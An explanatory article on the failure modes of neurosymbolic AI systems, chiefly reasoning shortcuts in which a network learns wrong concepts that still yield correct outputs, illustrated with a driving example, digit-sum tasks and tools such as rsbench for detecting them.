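# Failure modes and trustworthiness of neurosymbolic AI systems

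## What neurosymbolic systems are and what they promise

A neurosymbolic system combines a component that learns from data, usually a neural network, with one that reasons by explicit rules. The network processes raw input such as pixels, sound, or free text. The symbolic component works with statements such as "there is a pedestrian" and derives conclusions from them using rules that a person can read. Researchers have built such systems since at least the 1990s. Interest rose sharply once large language models came into wide use, because a rule base or a logic program looked like a remedy for the models' errors.

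Researchers disagree about what counts as neurosymbolic. Hitzler, Shimizu and colleagues, in *(Actual) Neurosymbolic AI*, the record of a July 2025 research seminar, list as open questions whether the learning part must be neural, how tightly the learning and symbolic parts must be coupled, and whether a large language model already counts by itself. One well-known classification, summarised in *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti, 2026), has six types and begins with conventional neural networks, which stretches the term rather far. For questions of trust, a narrower definition is more useful: a system with a learned part, a symbolic part, and an identifiable point where one passes its results to the other.

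### Why combine the two parts

Neural networks took over image recognition and language processing because they learn regularities from examples, so nobody has to write down what a pedestrian looks like. But this also means that nobody has specified what a network will do with the next example. *Neurosymbolic AI* (d'Avila Garcez and Lamb, 2020) lists common criticisms of neural networks: they are open to adversarial attacks (inputs altered on purpose to cause an error), they offer no explanation that a person can check, and training them requires large amounts of data and energy.

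AI systems have become far more capable since then, but their predictability has improved much less. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) synthesises the evidence on general-purpose AI with the help of over 100 experts. The law firm Hogan Lovells, reading the report for its relevance to litigation, highlights the finding that performance remains "jagged", meaning that leading systems do well on complex tasks but still fail at some that look simple. This matters in practice because, according to a passage the firm also quotes, developers find it hard to "foresee or confidently rule out specific failures".

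Not everyone agrees that adding symbols would fix these faults. In 2022, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued in the Communications of the ACM article *Neurosymbolic AI* that the faults came from supervised learning, in which people label the training examples. He expected many of them to essentially disappear once networks learned generically instead. Language models do most of their learning in roughly that way, and their abilities are still uneven, so his prediction has not held up so far. That doesn't mean a symbolic component would do any better.

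Rule-based programs, by contrast, always do exactly what their rules entail, and a reader can follow the derivation. The expert system MYCIN, built in the 1970s, advised physicians on meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood, and it scored about as well as specialists on the kinds of cases it was designed for. *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) gives the example of a user who reports cholera bacteria in a patient's intestines. MYCIN recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of cholera long before then. McCarthy called such programs "brittle" because they are difficult to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually give no sign that a case lies outside it.

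Adding more rules does not generally solve the problem. Asim Munawar of IBM told Communications of the ACM that encoding all human knowledge by hand "has been tried and failed". MYCIN was also limited because it accepted only single words and standard phrases as answers to its questions, so a physician had to examine the patient and turn the findings into facts. A neurosymbolic system uses a neural network for this step instead of a physician.

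### One image, from camera to decision

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) uses a simplified driving task to explain how neurosymbolic systems work. The task is based on BDD-OIA, a collection of dashcam images, and is small enough to compute by hand.

A camera in a car produces an image. A neural network, the *concept extractor*, turns the image into probabilities for three *concepts*, which are named properties that a person can read: "green light", "red light" and "pedestrian". The system's *knowledge* is the set of rules supplied to it, here a single formula stating that the car stops if and only if there is a red light or a pedestrian. The *inference layer* derives the output, stop or go, from the concepts and the knowledge.

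Suppose that for one image the extractor returns probabilities of 0.9 for red light, 0.2 for pedestrian and 0.1 for green light. Three yes-or-no concepts allow eight combinations, each called a *concept vector*. The system computes a vector's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its parts, which assumes that the concepts are independent given the image (the *independence assumption*). The rule does not use green light, so the table sums the probabilities of vectors that differ only in that concept.

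| Red light | Pedestrian | Probability | Output under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | stop |
| yes | no | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | stop |
| no | yes | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | stop |
| no | no | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | go |

The three rows for "stop" add up to 0.92 and "go" gets the remaining 0.08, so the car stops. The same multiplication gives a probability of 0.09 to a red and a green light together. A single traffic light never shows both, but the knowledge contains no rule that excludes this, and the inference layer has no other source of information about traffic lights.

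All this depends on the symbol "pedestrian" actually standing for pedestrians. The link between a symbol and what it stands for in the world is its *grounding*. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, compared a purely symbolic system to a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, who goes from one meaningless symbol to the next without ever reaching a meaning. He proposed grounding the elementary symbols in detectors of sensory features, and saw neural networks as a natural candidate for learning them.

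In the driving system, the detector is the concept extractor. Labelling every concept in every image is expensive, so developers usually train on images labelled only with the correct action. These labels don't identify which pixels show a pedestrian, so the network may learn a wrong grounding that still produces correct actions. Researchers call this failure a *reasoning shortcut*.

### Where the rules go

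Designers have combined neural networks with symbolic rules in many ways. Three of these cover the cases that matter most for trust because they put the rules in different places: a layer after the network, the network's training, and a solver that works on formulas written by a language model.

The driving calculation above is an example of the reasoning layer. Its best-known form is a programming language that Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, built by letting neural networks supply the probabilities in an existing logic language, ProbLog. In the notation of Marconato and colleagues, the probability of an output *y* for an input *x* under the knowledge *K* is

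$$p(y \mid x; K) = \frac{1}{Z_x} \sum_{c} \mathbb{1}\{(c, y) \models K\}\; p(c \mid x)$$

The sum runs over all concept vectors *c*. The term in braces is 1 if the vector and the output together satisfy the knowledge and 0 otherwise, so inconsistent combinations add nothing to the sum. The extractor assigns probability *p*(*c* | *x*) to each vector. Dividing by *Z* makes the probabilities of all outputs add up to 1. In the driving example, *Z* is 1 because every concept vector is consistent with exactly one action.

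Because the formula consists of additions and multiplications, a training procedure can work backwards through it to compute how each concept probability should change. Suppose the image above is labelled "stop". Raising the red-light probability slightly raises the probability of stopping by 0.8 times as much, but for the pedestrian the factor is only 0.1. Training therefore pushes hardest on whichever concept already explains the label. If the image actually shows a pedestrian and no red light, training mostly reinforces the wrong concept.

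When the rules leave less room for confusion, the method works well. Manhaeve and colleagues trained a network on pairs of handwritten digits, labeling each pair only with its sum. The program defined addition, and the network learned to read single digits without labels for them. The obvious difficulty is the amount of computation, since thirty yes-or-no concepts already allow more than a billion vectors. DeepProbLog compiles the rules into a compact circuit of sums and products, which helps in practice but cannot remove the worst case.

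Reasoning layers are also now used around language models. *PL-Guard* (2026) describes a safety filter in which a language model estimates the probability that statements about a prompt and its response are true, and ProbLog applies the policy. On XSTest, a benchmark for such filters, 22.0% of harmful requests got through with the base model, 6.0% with another language model as judge, and 0.5% with the ProbLog filter. The filter achieved this large drop with a policy curated by hand. A filter can also lower this share by refusing more requests overall, so a full evaluation must also measure how often it refuses harmless ones.

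Used as a training penalty, the rules never touch the output directly. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, add a term to the loss, the number that training tries to make small:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{existing loss} + w \cdot \text{semantic loss}$$

The weight *w* sets how much the rules count. The semantic loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a vector drawn from the network's outputs satisfies the rule. For the car, if the correct action is "stop", that probability is 0.92 and the loss is about 0.08 (with natural logarithms). If the correct action is "go", the probability is 0.08 and the loss is about 2.5, which strongly pushes the network to revise the concepts. After training, developers can discard the rules and have a single network produce both the concepts and the action. The system then needs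 less computation to run, but no component is left to prevent the combination "red light, go".

The two methods also accept different kinds of logic. *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (2024) points out that the semantic loss is limited to propositional logic, which combines a fixed set of yes-or-no statements, while DeepProbLog works with first-order logic. First-order rules can contain variables, so a single rule can cover any pedestrian in any lane.

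In the solver arrangement of *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023), a language model translates a word problem into formulas, a step called *formalisation*. A *solver*, a program that decides by exact rules what follows from formulas, then computes the answer, and a last step puts it back into words. Across five sets of logic problems, the method beat plain prompting of the same models by 39.2% on average, and step-by-step prompting by 18.4%. These margins were measured on 2023 models and may not hold for today's. The method still guarantees faithful reasoning only "as long as the problem formulation is correct". If the language model writes "and" instead of "or" when translating the traffic rule, the solver will correctly derive from the wrong formula that the car may drive through a red light whenever the crossing is empty.

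Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026), in *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, split the work further. One language model translates a written policy into a logic program once, in advance. For each question, a second model fills in a form with the relevant facts, without seeing the policy, and a solver applies the program to those facts. On airline baggage fees, the three larger models they tested reached accuracies of 0.94 to 1.00 with this method, but no more than 0.38 when given the policy as text. On income tax, all four models scored 0.31 with the method. Models of very different sizes are unlikely to misread the questions to exactly the same extent, so the translated rules probably limit accuracy. Nair and colleagues report gaps in some of their translations.

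### The four promised benefits

Marconato and colleagues name four benefits of systems like the driving example: performance, validity, reusable concepts and interpretability.

They use "performance" to mean that the system remains a deep network, able to learn from raw and complicated inputs. Rules can also raise accuracy, especially when labels are scarce. Xu and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits with only 100 labelled images. Adding the rule that each image shows exactly one digit let the network learn from unlabelled images as well, and raised its accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. But penalising the same network for indecision, without using any logic, raised its accuracy to 96.3%, and a purely neural competitor reached 98.9%. The benefit also depends on the task. When Nair and colleagues turned to a workplace-conduct policy with simple rules and vague terms, accuracy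 was between 0.93 and 0.97 with or without the solver, because the hard part was judging whether a term applied, which the language model did in both cases.

Validity means that the outputs and the predicted concepts together obey the supplied rules. Swarat Chaudhuri of the University of Texas at Austin gave Communications of the ACM the example of a bank transfer, in which money that leaves one account must arrive in another regardless of which networks are involved. A reasoning layer like DeepProbLog's assigns probability zero to any output that would break the rules. Systems that instead use training penalties or fuzzy logic, which replaces true and false with degrees of truth, may not have this guarantee.

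Reuse means that a concept learned for one task can serve in another. The digit reader trained on sums of single digits also handles multi-digit numbers without further training. Interpretability means that a user can ask why the car stopped and get an answer in terms of concepts and rules, such as a red light detected with a score of 0.9. Users can also correct the rules. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a system that compiles an organisation's policies into a logic engine for reviewing compliance, in which legal experts can inspect and edit each rule component without affecting unrelated rules.

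Two of these benefits, reuse and interpretability, depend on correct grounding, as Marconato and colleagues stress. A system can be accurate and valid on its test data while its concepts mean something other than what their names suggest. In that case, the explanation it gives for stopping is false, and its pedestrian detector can't be reliably reused in another car.

### Five meanings of "trust"

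Advocates of neurosymbolic AI often promise trustworthiness. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb report the argument that an "ultimately trustworthy" AI system needs a sound reasoning layer on top of deep learning. Hitzler and colleagues quote the consultancy Gartner, which expects the combination to produce "more robust and trustworthy AI models". "Trustworthy" could mean at least five things here, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

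It could mean *correct outputs*, so that the car stops when it should. Accuracy on test data measures this, and most published results are of this kind.

It could mean *obedience to the rules*, or validity. Suppose the extractor misses a pedestrian on a road without a red light, and the car drives on. The output is wrong and someone may die, but the system has still obeyed its rule, because the rule applies to the concepts the extractor predicts rather than to what is actually on the street.

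A system can produce correct and valid outputs without having *correct concepts*. For example, a car whose "red light" concept responds to pedestrians will stop for them, so no test that checks only its actions on such images will expose the mistake.

*Honest uncertainty* means that the system's probabilities match how often it is right. Among all the images for which it puts the probability of "stop" at 0.92, stopping should be the right action in about 92 of every 100, and the same standard applies to each concept. The inference layer cannot guarantee this, because its arithmetic is exact but its inputs come from the extractor. If the extractor assigns a probability of 0.99 to a red light that isn't there, the system will make a confident decision from false information.

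The last meaning is *resistance to change or attack*, which means that the system continues to work when inputs differ from those in training or when somebody has tampered with them. Nair and colleagues tested a mild version by rewording each question in six ways, for instance with a frustrated tone or distracting details. With one model, accuracy on baggage fees fell from 1.00 to 0.98 when a solver applied the rules, and from 0.38 to 0.27 when the model worked from the policy text. This is good evidence about ordinary variation in how people write, but an attacker would look for the most damaging alteration. A concept extractor that reads images is still a neural network, so it is vulnerable to pixel changes that people can hardly see.

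## Right answers from wrong concepts

The driving system's single rule is that the car stops if and only if there is a red light or a pedestrian. Suppose its concept extractor outputs "red light" whenever either one is in view, and never outputs "pedestrian". The car still stops for both and drives on when the road is clear. As long as the extractor keeps detecting both, every action is correct, even on new images, and follows from the rule.

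This car gets every "stop" and "go" label right, so its training loss is as low as it can be. A car with correct concepts would have exactly the same loss. Minimising the loss therefore does not favour either car, as Marconato and colleagues point out in their 2026 overview.

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gives the formal definition of a reasoning shortcut: the system reaches the highest possible likelihood on the training data (the probability it gives to the correct labels), but its concepts differ from the true ones. More examples or longer training can correct a network that has simply learned badly, because it produces wrong outputs, but a shortcut leaves no wrong outputs to learn from.

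This is easy to overlook for anyone used to ordinary logic programs, where the programmer defines "pedestrian" and the name keeps that meaning. In a neurosymbolic system, the name is attached to one of the network's outputs, and only training determines what that output responds to. The 2026 overview gives the example of a program that adds two digits, with ten symbols for the left digit and ten for the right. A trained network might well use the left-hand symbols for the right digit and vice versa, since the sum is the same either way.

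### Reusing the concepts

The wrong concepts begin to cause problems when somebody reuses them for a second purpose. In the best-known example, from Marconato and colleagues in 2023, developers move the car's extractor to an autonomous ambulance and add a rule that the ambulance may cross a red light in an emergency if nobody is in the road. When a pedestrian steps out, the extractor outputs a red light and no pedestrian, so the new rule allows the ambulance to go and it drives at the pedestrian. The new rule is sensible and the inference layer applies it correctly. The extractor made the same error in the car, but there it did not affect any action.

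*Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) describes the same pattern in general terms, with the error surfacing only later, in tasks that reuse the concepts. The problem can also arise in the original car. Suppose the developers later add a "stop sign" concept and a rule that the car must stop at one. The "red light" output already responds to things that are not red lights, and a stop sign calls for the same action, so with further training the system may also learn to equate stop signs with red lights.

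Formal verification also reuses the extractor's concepts. To prove that the car always stops when there is a pedestrian, an engineer has to rely on the extractor to define what a pedestrian is. For the car above, the proof would succeed trivially because its "pedestrian" concept is never true, and it would establish nothing about people in the road.

### Counting the wrong groundings

Some tasks invite shortcuts and others exclude them, and a fairly simple calculation separates the two. It ignores pixels and looks only at how true concepts turn into predicted ones. Let *g* be the vector of concepts that are really present in an image, and let α be the *remapping*, the function that takes each true vector *g* to the vector that the extractor predicts for such images. A correct extractor has α(*g*) = *g* for every *g*. Let β(*c*) be the output that the rules assign to a concept vector *c*.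 The outputs stay correct if

$$\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \quad \text{for every } g \text{ in the training data}$$

Every remapping that meets this condition, apart from the correct one, is a *deterministic* shortcut, so called because it always turns the same true vector into the same predicted vector. To count them, go through all the remappings that the network could learn, add 1 for each that meets the condition, and subtract 1 for the correct one:

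$$\text{number of shortcuts} = \sum_{\alpha} \mathbb{1}\{\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \text{ for every } g \text{ in the training data}\} \; - \; 1$$

Any result above zero means the task allows shortcuts. The formula assumes that each image determines which concepts are present, that each concept vector maps to exactly one output, and that the training labels are consistent with the rules.

A task with two bits has few enough possible remappings to count by hand. The system receives images of two binary digits and must output their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are equal. The table shows the correct remapping and two of the shortcuts.

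| True bits | XOR | Correct | Merging | Flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Each of the four true pairs can map to any of four predicted pairs, which gives 256 possible remappings. The output stays right only if both equal pairs map to equal pairs, which can happen in 2 × 2 = 4 ways, and both unequal pairs map to unequal pairs, which can also happen in 4 ways. So 4 × 4 = 16 remappings are valid, and 15 of them are shortcuts.

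If the same network instead reads each bit separately, it can compute only four functions: keep the bit, flip it, always answer 0, or always answer 1. The two constant functions give the wrong XOR when the bits differ. Keeping the bit is correct. Flipping is the only remaining shortcut, since it gets every bit wrong but leaves the XOR unchanged. The merging remapping is no longer possible because it reads a 1 on the right differently depending on the bit on the left.

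The number of valid remappings grows quickly with the size of the task. If *M* concept vectors lead to the same output, an unrestricted extractor can remap them among themselves in *M*ᴹ ways. In the driving task, which has three concepts, six of the eight vectors lead to "stop" and two to "go". That gives 6⁶ × 2² = 186,624 valid remappings, all but one of them shortcuts. Most are bizarre, such as one that reports a pedestrian and no red light when all three concepts are present but is right the rest of the time. The count measures how much the labels leave undetermined, not the probability that training goes wrong.

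Changing the type of inference layer neither adds nor removes deterministic shortcuts. DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and systems based on fuzzy logic handle uncertain concepts differently, but when the extractor outputs one concept vector with certainty, they all produce the same result as ordinary logic.

The driving rule doesn't distinguish between its two dangers, so exchanging "pedestrian" and "red light" in the formula leaves its meaning unchanged. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) trace shortcuts to symmetries in the constraints in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*. Tasks that unfold over time also have such symmetries, for instance when an agent must collect a pickaxe and a gem in either order. Looking for exchangeable values is a useful first check, but a task without them can still allow shortcuts.

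### Why perfect data may not be enough

Suppose a network learns to read digits from two sums. Images of a 4 and a 5 have the label 9, and images of a 3 and a 2 have the label 5. A network that reads the 4 as 3, the 5 as 6, the 3 as 1 and the 2 as 4 gets both sums right. Adding two examples from the 2026 overview, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, rules out every shortcut. Two identical digits that sum to 10 must both be 5. The 4 must then be read as 4 to make 9, and the 3 as 3 to make 8, which means the 2 must be read as 2. Even a million more images of the original pairs would not rule out any of the shortcuts.

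For XOR and for the car, no such example exists. The counts above already assume that every combination of concepts occurs in training, that no label is wrong, and that the rules are correct and complete. Marconato and colleagues state the general result that if the rules map different concept vectors to the same output, and the extractor is flexible enough, even infinite data do not determine the concepts. Such rules can still be correct. A car should stop both for red lights and for pedestrians, so any correct rule for stopping will map several situations to the same action.

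*Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that if there are no deterministic shortcuts, every model that reaches the maximum likelihood has learned the correct concepts. The condition therefore also rules out shortcuts in which the extractor splits probability between concepts, even though the formula above does not count them. For example, an extractor might give an image of a pedestrian probability 0.5 of being "red light only" and 0.5 of being "pedestrian only". Both lead to "stop", so the output still has probability 1. Once two valid remappings exist, there are infinitely many such mixtures between them.

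The theorem rules out hedging in a task without deterministic shortcuts only if the inference layer meets a condition called *extremality*. Roughly, spreading probability over concept vectors that lead to different outputs must never help. DeepProbLog satisfies extremality. If it splits probability evenly between digits that sum to 1 and digits that sum to 2, each sum gets only 0.5, whereas putting all the probability on the right digits would give the right sum a probability of 1. The semantic loss also meets the condition, as do fuzzy systems with some choices of operators.

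The theorem is a reason to design tasks whose count is zero, but it gives little assurance about the car, whose count is in the hundreds of thousands. It also applies to models that fit unlimited data perfectly, which no real model does. It would be more useful to developers to know how wrong the concepts can be when the outputs are nearly right.

In general, the concepts can be wrong without limit even when the outputs are right. Yang and colleagues proved this in 2024, and the 2026 overview presents the result in terms of two risks. The output risk is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct output, and the concept risk is the same average for the correct concept vector. Yang and colleagues also define the *complexity* of the rules as the number of concept vectors that the rules exclude for each label, averaged over the labels in the data. In the driving task,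 "go" excludes six of the eight vectors and "stop" excludes two, so the complexity is between two and six. The highest possible value is seven, when every label allows exactly one vector. Whenever the complexity is below the maximum, some extractor has an output risk of zero and a concept risk that grows beyond any bound.

The car from the beginning of this section is such a case. On an image of a pedestrian, as the probability the extractor assigns to "red light, no pedestrian" approaches 1, the probability it assigns to the true concept vector approaches 0. The concept error, measured as the negative logarithm of the latter probability, then grows without limit, while the output "stop" keeps its probability of 1. So no general formula can turn a low output error into an upper bound on the concept error. The proof shows only that a sufficiently flexible family of networks contains such an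 extractor, not that training will find it.

Wang and colleagues showed in 2023 that the concept error can be bounded for a restricted kind of system. The input must divide into *k* parts, such as separate digits, and the same network must read each part separately. The rules must also meet a condition: if all *k* parts show the same value, the output must determine that value. Addition meets this condition, because two 3s make 6 and two 4s make 8, but XOR does not, because two 0s and two 1s both give 0. If the condition holds, the concept error is at most a constant times the *k*-th root of the output error. For the sum of two digits this is a square root, so an output error of 1% would limit the concept error only to the order of 10%. If the condition fails, the outputs can be perfect while every concept is wrong, as when a network computing the XOR of two bits reads every 0 as 1 and every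 1 as 0.

### Outputs and concepts, measured side by side

In 2023, Marconato and colleagues tested how often training ends in a shortcut. They used two tasks, the parity of three bits and the sum of two handwritten digits, with every combination of concepts present in the training data. For each type of system, they trained models from different random starts until they had 30 that fitted the labels almost perfectly. On parity, all the models had learned shortcuts, whether they used DeepProbLog, the semantic loss or Logic Tensor Networks, which are based on fuzzy logic. On addition, 96.7% of the models using DeepProbLog had learned shortcuts, as had 82.9% of those using the semantic loss and 100% of those using Logic Tensor Networks.

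In the original DeepProbLog experiments, a network did learn to read digits from their sums, but it read each digit separately. The networks in the 2023 test received both digits together, so they could swap them or invent any other pair with the right sum. After the researchers modified the models to handle each concept separately, the share with shortcuts fell to zero on both tasks. For parity, a shared network is safe with three bits but not with two, because flipping all three bits changes the parity and so rules out the last remaining shortcut.

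Reading each digit separately is not enough to ensure that a network learns the right concepts when some combinations are missing from the data. In a variant of addition, the researchers trained on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. With the semantic loss, the network's F1 score was 99.3 for outputs and 0.2 for concepts. F1, given here on a scale from 0 to 100, combines the share of reported items that are right with the share of actual items found. The network had learned to misread the digits consistently, in a way that still produced the right sums.

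They also trained DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA, the full version of the driving data, which has 21 concepts and four possible actions. The table compares those scores with later ones from Bortolotti and colleagues. All scores are for DeepProbLog with correct rules and without concept labels.

| Task | Output F1 | Concept F1 | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits, 16 pairs in training | 85.1 | 0.1 | Marconato and colleagues, 2023 |
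| Driving, 21 concepts | 71.4 | 39.4 | Marconato and colleagues, 2023 |
| Sum of two digits | 98 | 99 | Bortolotti and colleagues |
| Whether the sum of two digits is odd | 99 | 43 | Bortolotti and colleagues |
| Classifying scenes of two to four objects | 99 | 25 | Bortolotti and colleagues |

The clearest evidence comes from two tasks measured by Bortolotti and colleagues, which use the same kind of handwritten digits and differ only in the label. When the label is the sum and the network reads each digit separately, the task provably has no shortcuts, and the learned concepts are almost perfect. When the label only states whether the sum is odd, the outputs are just as good, but the concept score drops by more than half. So the network was able to read the digits, but the weaker label did not make it do so.

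The driving result is harder to interpret. The output score of 71.4 is far from perfect, so some of the concept errors may be ordinary mistakes on difficult images. In the same experiments, adding concept labels to the training raised the concept score from 39.4 to 60.5, which suggests that around a third of the shortfall came from the missing labels. Some of the rest reflects poor annotation, since many images of left turns have the relevant concepts marked as absent. For certain actions, the system trained without concept labels predicted the same concept vector for every true situation, which looks much more like a shortcut than random error.

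The concepts improved, but the output score fell from 71.4 to 68.2. Developers commonly pick the model with the best output score, which here would have been the one with the worse concepts.

More recent work has found the same gap. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, measured concept scores of 4% and 25% for standard DeepProbLog on two tasks from rsbench, a benchmark suite for shortcuts, before applying a remedy that uses a few labelled examples. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Song and Hoehndorf, October 2026) still describes shortcuts as a systematic failure of systems that learn from output labels alone. One of its tests reduces the driving data to six binary concepts, which form 64 possible concept vectors, and two outputs, stop and go forward. An unrestricted extractor would have at least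 about 10⁹⁶ valid remappings, the number if the rule assigned half the vectors to each output.

Chance partly determines which of these a network learns. According to an earlier analysis summarised by Song and Hoehndorf, the best solutions for extractors that rely on the independence assumption make every concept certain, and these solutions lie in separate flat regions of the loss. The random initial weights determine which region training reaches. Two runs of the same code on the same data can therefore produce equally accurate cars that have learned different concepts of a pedestrian and apply them with confidence.

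### When the system learns the rules as well

In the cases so far, the rules were correct and fixed. Some systems instead learn the rules from data, together with the concepts. Nobody has to write the rules by hand, but training is less constrained. Bortolotti and colleagues extended the theory to this case.

Bortolotti and colleagues first had to define a correct solution, because concepts learned in this way have no names. A system might use its third concept for red lights and swap true and false, which is fine if its rules account for this. They therefore accept any solution that matches the true concepts and rules after such renaming. A *joint reasoning shortcut* fits the data equally well, but its concepts, its rules or both are wrong in a way that no renaming can correct.

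Their main example asks whether the sum of two digits is odd. The training data contain pairs of even digits, pairs of odd digits, and pairs with an odd digit followed by an even one. A model can fit all of them by learning to label each digit 1 if it is odd and 0 if it is even, then subtracting the second label from the first. This correctly gives 0, 0 and 1. But for an even digit followed by an odd one, which never occurred in training, it gives −1 instead of 1. The model has learned simpler concepts and a simpler rule than the real ones, and networks are known to tend towards simple solutions.

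Many more shortcuts are possible when a system learns its rules as well as its concepts. For this task with digits from 0 to 4, Bortolotti and colleagues report 64 ordinary shortcuts and about 100,000 joint ones. In their experiments on the full range of digits, a system called Deep Symbolic Learning scored 94 on outputs and 7 on concepts. When the researchers tested the learned rules separately by giving them the true concepts, the rules scored 52, about what guessing would score on a two-answer question. On the scenes with several objects, two other systems scored 99 on outputs and 1 on rules.

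A model was then tested on the untrained order, an even digit followed by an odd one. Its output score was 99 on familiar kinds of pairs and 1 on the new kind. Labelling all the concepts in training raised the score on new pairs only to 40, because a model can learn the correct concepts and still combine them incorrectly. Supervising the rules but not the concepts left the score at 1. Supervising both raised it to 97, although the rules still scored only 69 on the new pairs. Systems that learn both concepts and rules are meant to avoid the need for such full supervision.

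Language models that invent their own concepts and write programs that use them show a related fault called symbol hallucination. The theory above does not cover it because there is no fixed set of rules to count against.

### What shortcuts leave intact

Marconato and colleagues concede in their 2026 overview that shortcuts are not a problem when accurate and valid outputs are the only goal. By definition, shortcuts do not affect accuracy on familiar data. In systems with a reasoning layer, they do not affect validity either, since it depends only on the predicted concepts. Many confusions are also harmless in practice. If no rule will ever treat a traffic cone differently from a fallen branch, a car can safely group them as obstacles.

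The defence holds for a system that keeps the same rules, encounters the same combinations of concepts as in training, and has no users who rely on its explanations. These conditions are easy to break without noticing. The network that learned from two sums read a 4 as 3 and a 3 as 1, so the first time it is given those two familiar digits together, it will answer 4 instead of 7, which still follows from the rules of addition because 3 and 1 make 4.

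## Detecting and correcting wrongly learned concepts

Output scores do not reveal a shortcut, so developers have to analyse the task before training or inspect the concepts of a trained model. Analysing the task is cheaper, and it can show that the planned labels cannot uniquely determine the concept "pedestrian" before any money is spent on training.

### Checking the task in advance

Counting wrong groundings by hand is feasible for two bits, but the number of remappings grows rapidly with more concepts. The benchmark suite rsbench therefore includes a tool, countrss, that uses a solver to do the counting. Marconato and colleagues explain how it works in their 2026 overview. The tool represents each remapping as a grid of zeros and ones, with a row for each true concept value and a column for each predicted one. A 1 in the row "pedestrian" and the column "red light" means that the network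 reports pedestrians as red lights. The tool then builds a logical formula that a grid satisfies only if it still gives the correct label for every training example, and an approximate counting program estimates how many solutions the formula has. With high probability, the estimate is close to the true number.

The count assumes that the network processes each object separately, because otherwise the formula would have far more variables than current solvers can handle. The count can therefore be much too low for a network that processes the whole image at once. In the XOR task, it is 1 instead of 15. The developer also has to know which combinations of true concepts occur in the training data, which is usually unknown in real applications.

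In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino ask only whether any shortcut exists. They treat this as a constraint satisfaction problem, in which each variable must be given a value so that all constraints are met, as in a sudoku. Here the variables are the network's outputs, the values are concept names, and the constraints come from the task. The task is free of shortcuts if only the intended naming satisfies every constraint. Suppose four outputs should stand for the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the task requires only that the first and last add up to 3 and that the middle two do as well. Even if each name must be used exactly once, eight namings satisfy these constraints, and seven of them are wrong.

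A task has their *discrimination property* if exchanging two names in a valid naming always breaks a constraint. They prove that every shortcut-free task has this property if each concept has exactly one output and each output exactly one concept. The four-digit task lacks the property because exchanging 1 and 2 leaves both sums at 3, so the task must have shortcuts.

A task that has the property may still have shortcuts. For example, suppose a traffic signal runs from red to green to amber and back to red, and the rules state only this order. Exchanging any two names reverses the order and breaks a rule. But a network can label red as "green", green as "amber" and amber as "red" without changing the order. The counterexample in the paper does the same with the numbers 0, 1 and 2. Checking for the property can therefore reveal faults but can't rule them out.

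Certifying that a task is free of shortcuts requires a search through the alternative namings. This problem is coNP-complete. One wrong naming is enough to disprove the claim and is quick to check, but computer scientists expect no fast general method for proving that none exists. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, which is generally harder still, and finding the smallest set of extra constraints that removes them is NP-hard. These are worst-case results. On eight tasks from rsbench, the search took about half a second or less per task, although it stopped after 10,000 namings. The table shows five of the eight.

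| Task | Network outputs | Shortcuts if names may repeat | Shortcuts if each name occurs once |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of two bits | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Sums of digits from 0 to 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Sums of two even or two odd digits | 10 | 35 | 1 |
| Patterns of coloured shapes | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 |
| Driving (BDD-OIA) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |

The researchers used only a few synthetic samples for the shapes and the driving scenes, so the full data may exclude some of these shortcuts. Despite the zero in the second row, that task is safe only if something prevents the network from merging digits. Otherwise, the network can read 2 as 4, 3 as 1 and 4 as 2 and still get the training sums 2 + 3 and 2 + 4 right, while reading both 1s and 3s as 1. The car that reports pedestrians as red lights merges two concepts in the same way, so a check that assumes each concept has its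 own name would miss it.

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino also tested an automatic repair, which fixes the meaning of one output at a time until no shortcut remains. It succeeded on six of the eight tasks. On BDD-OIA it had to fix the meaning of all 21 outputs, so the developer would have to specify the whole grounding anyway.

### Checking a trained model

The obvious way to test a trained model is to compare its concepts with labels on a sample of images. A related measure, *concept collapse*, is roughly the share of available concept values that the network never uses. A network that reads ten digits with only three symbols has a collapse of 0.7. One that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 still uses both symbols, so its collapse is zero despite the error.

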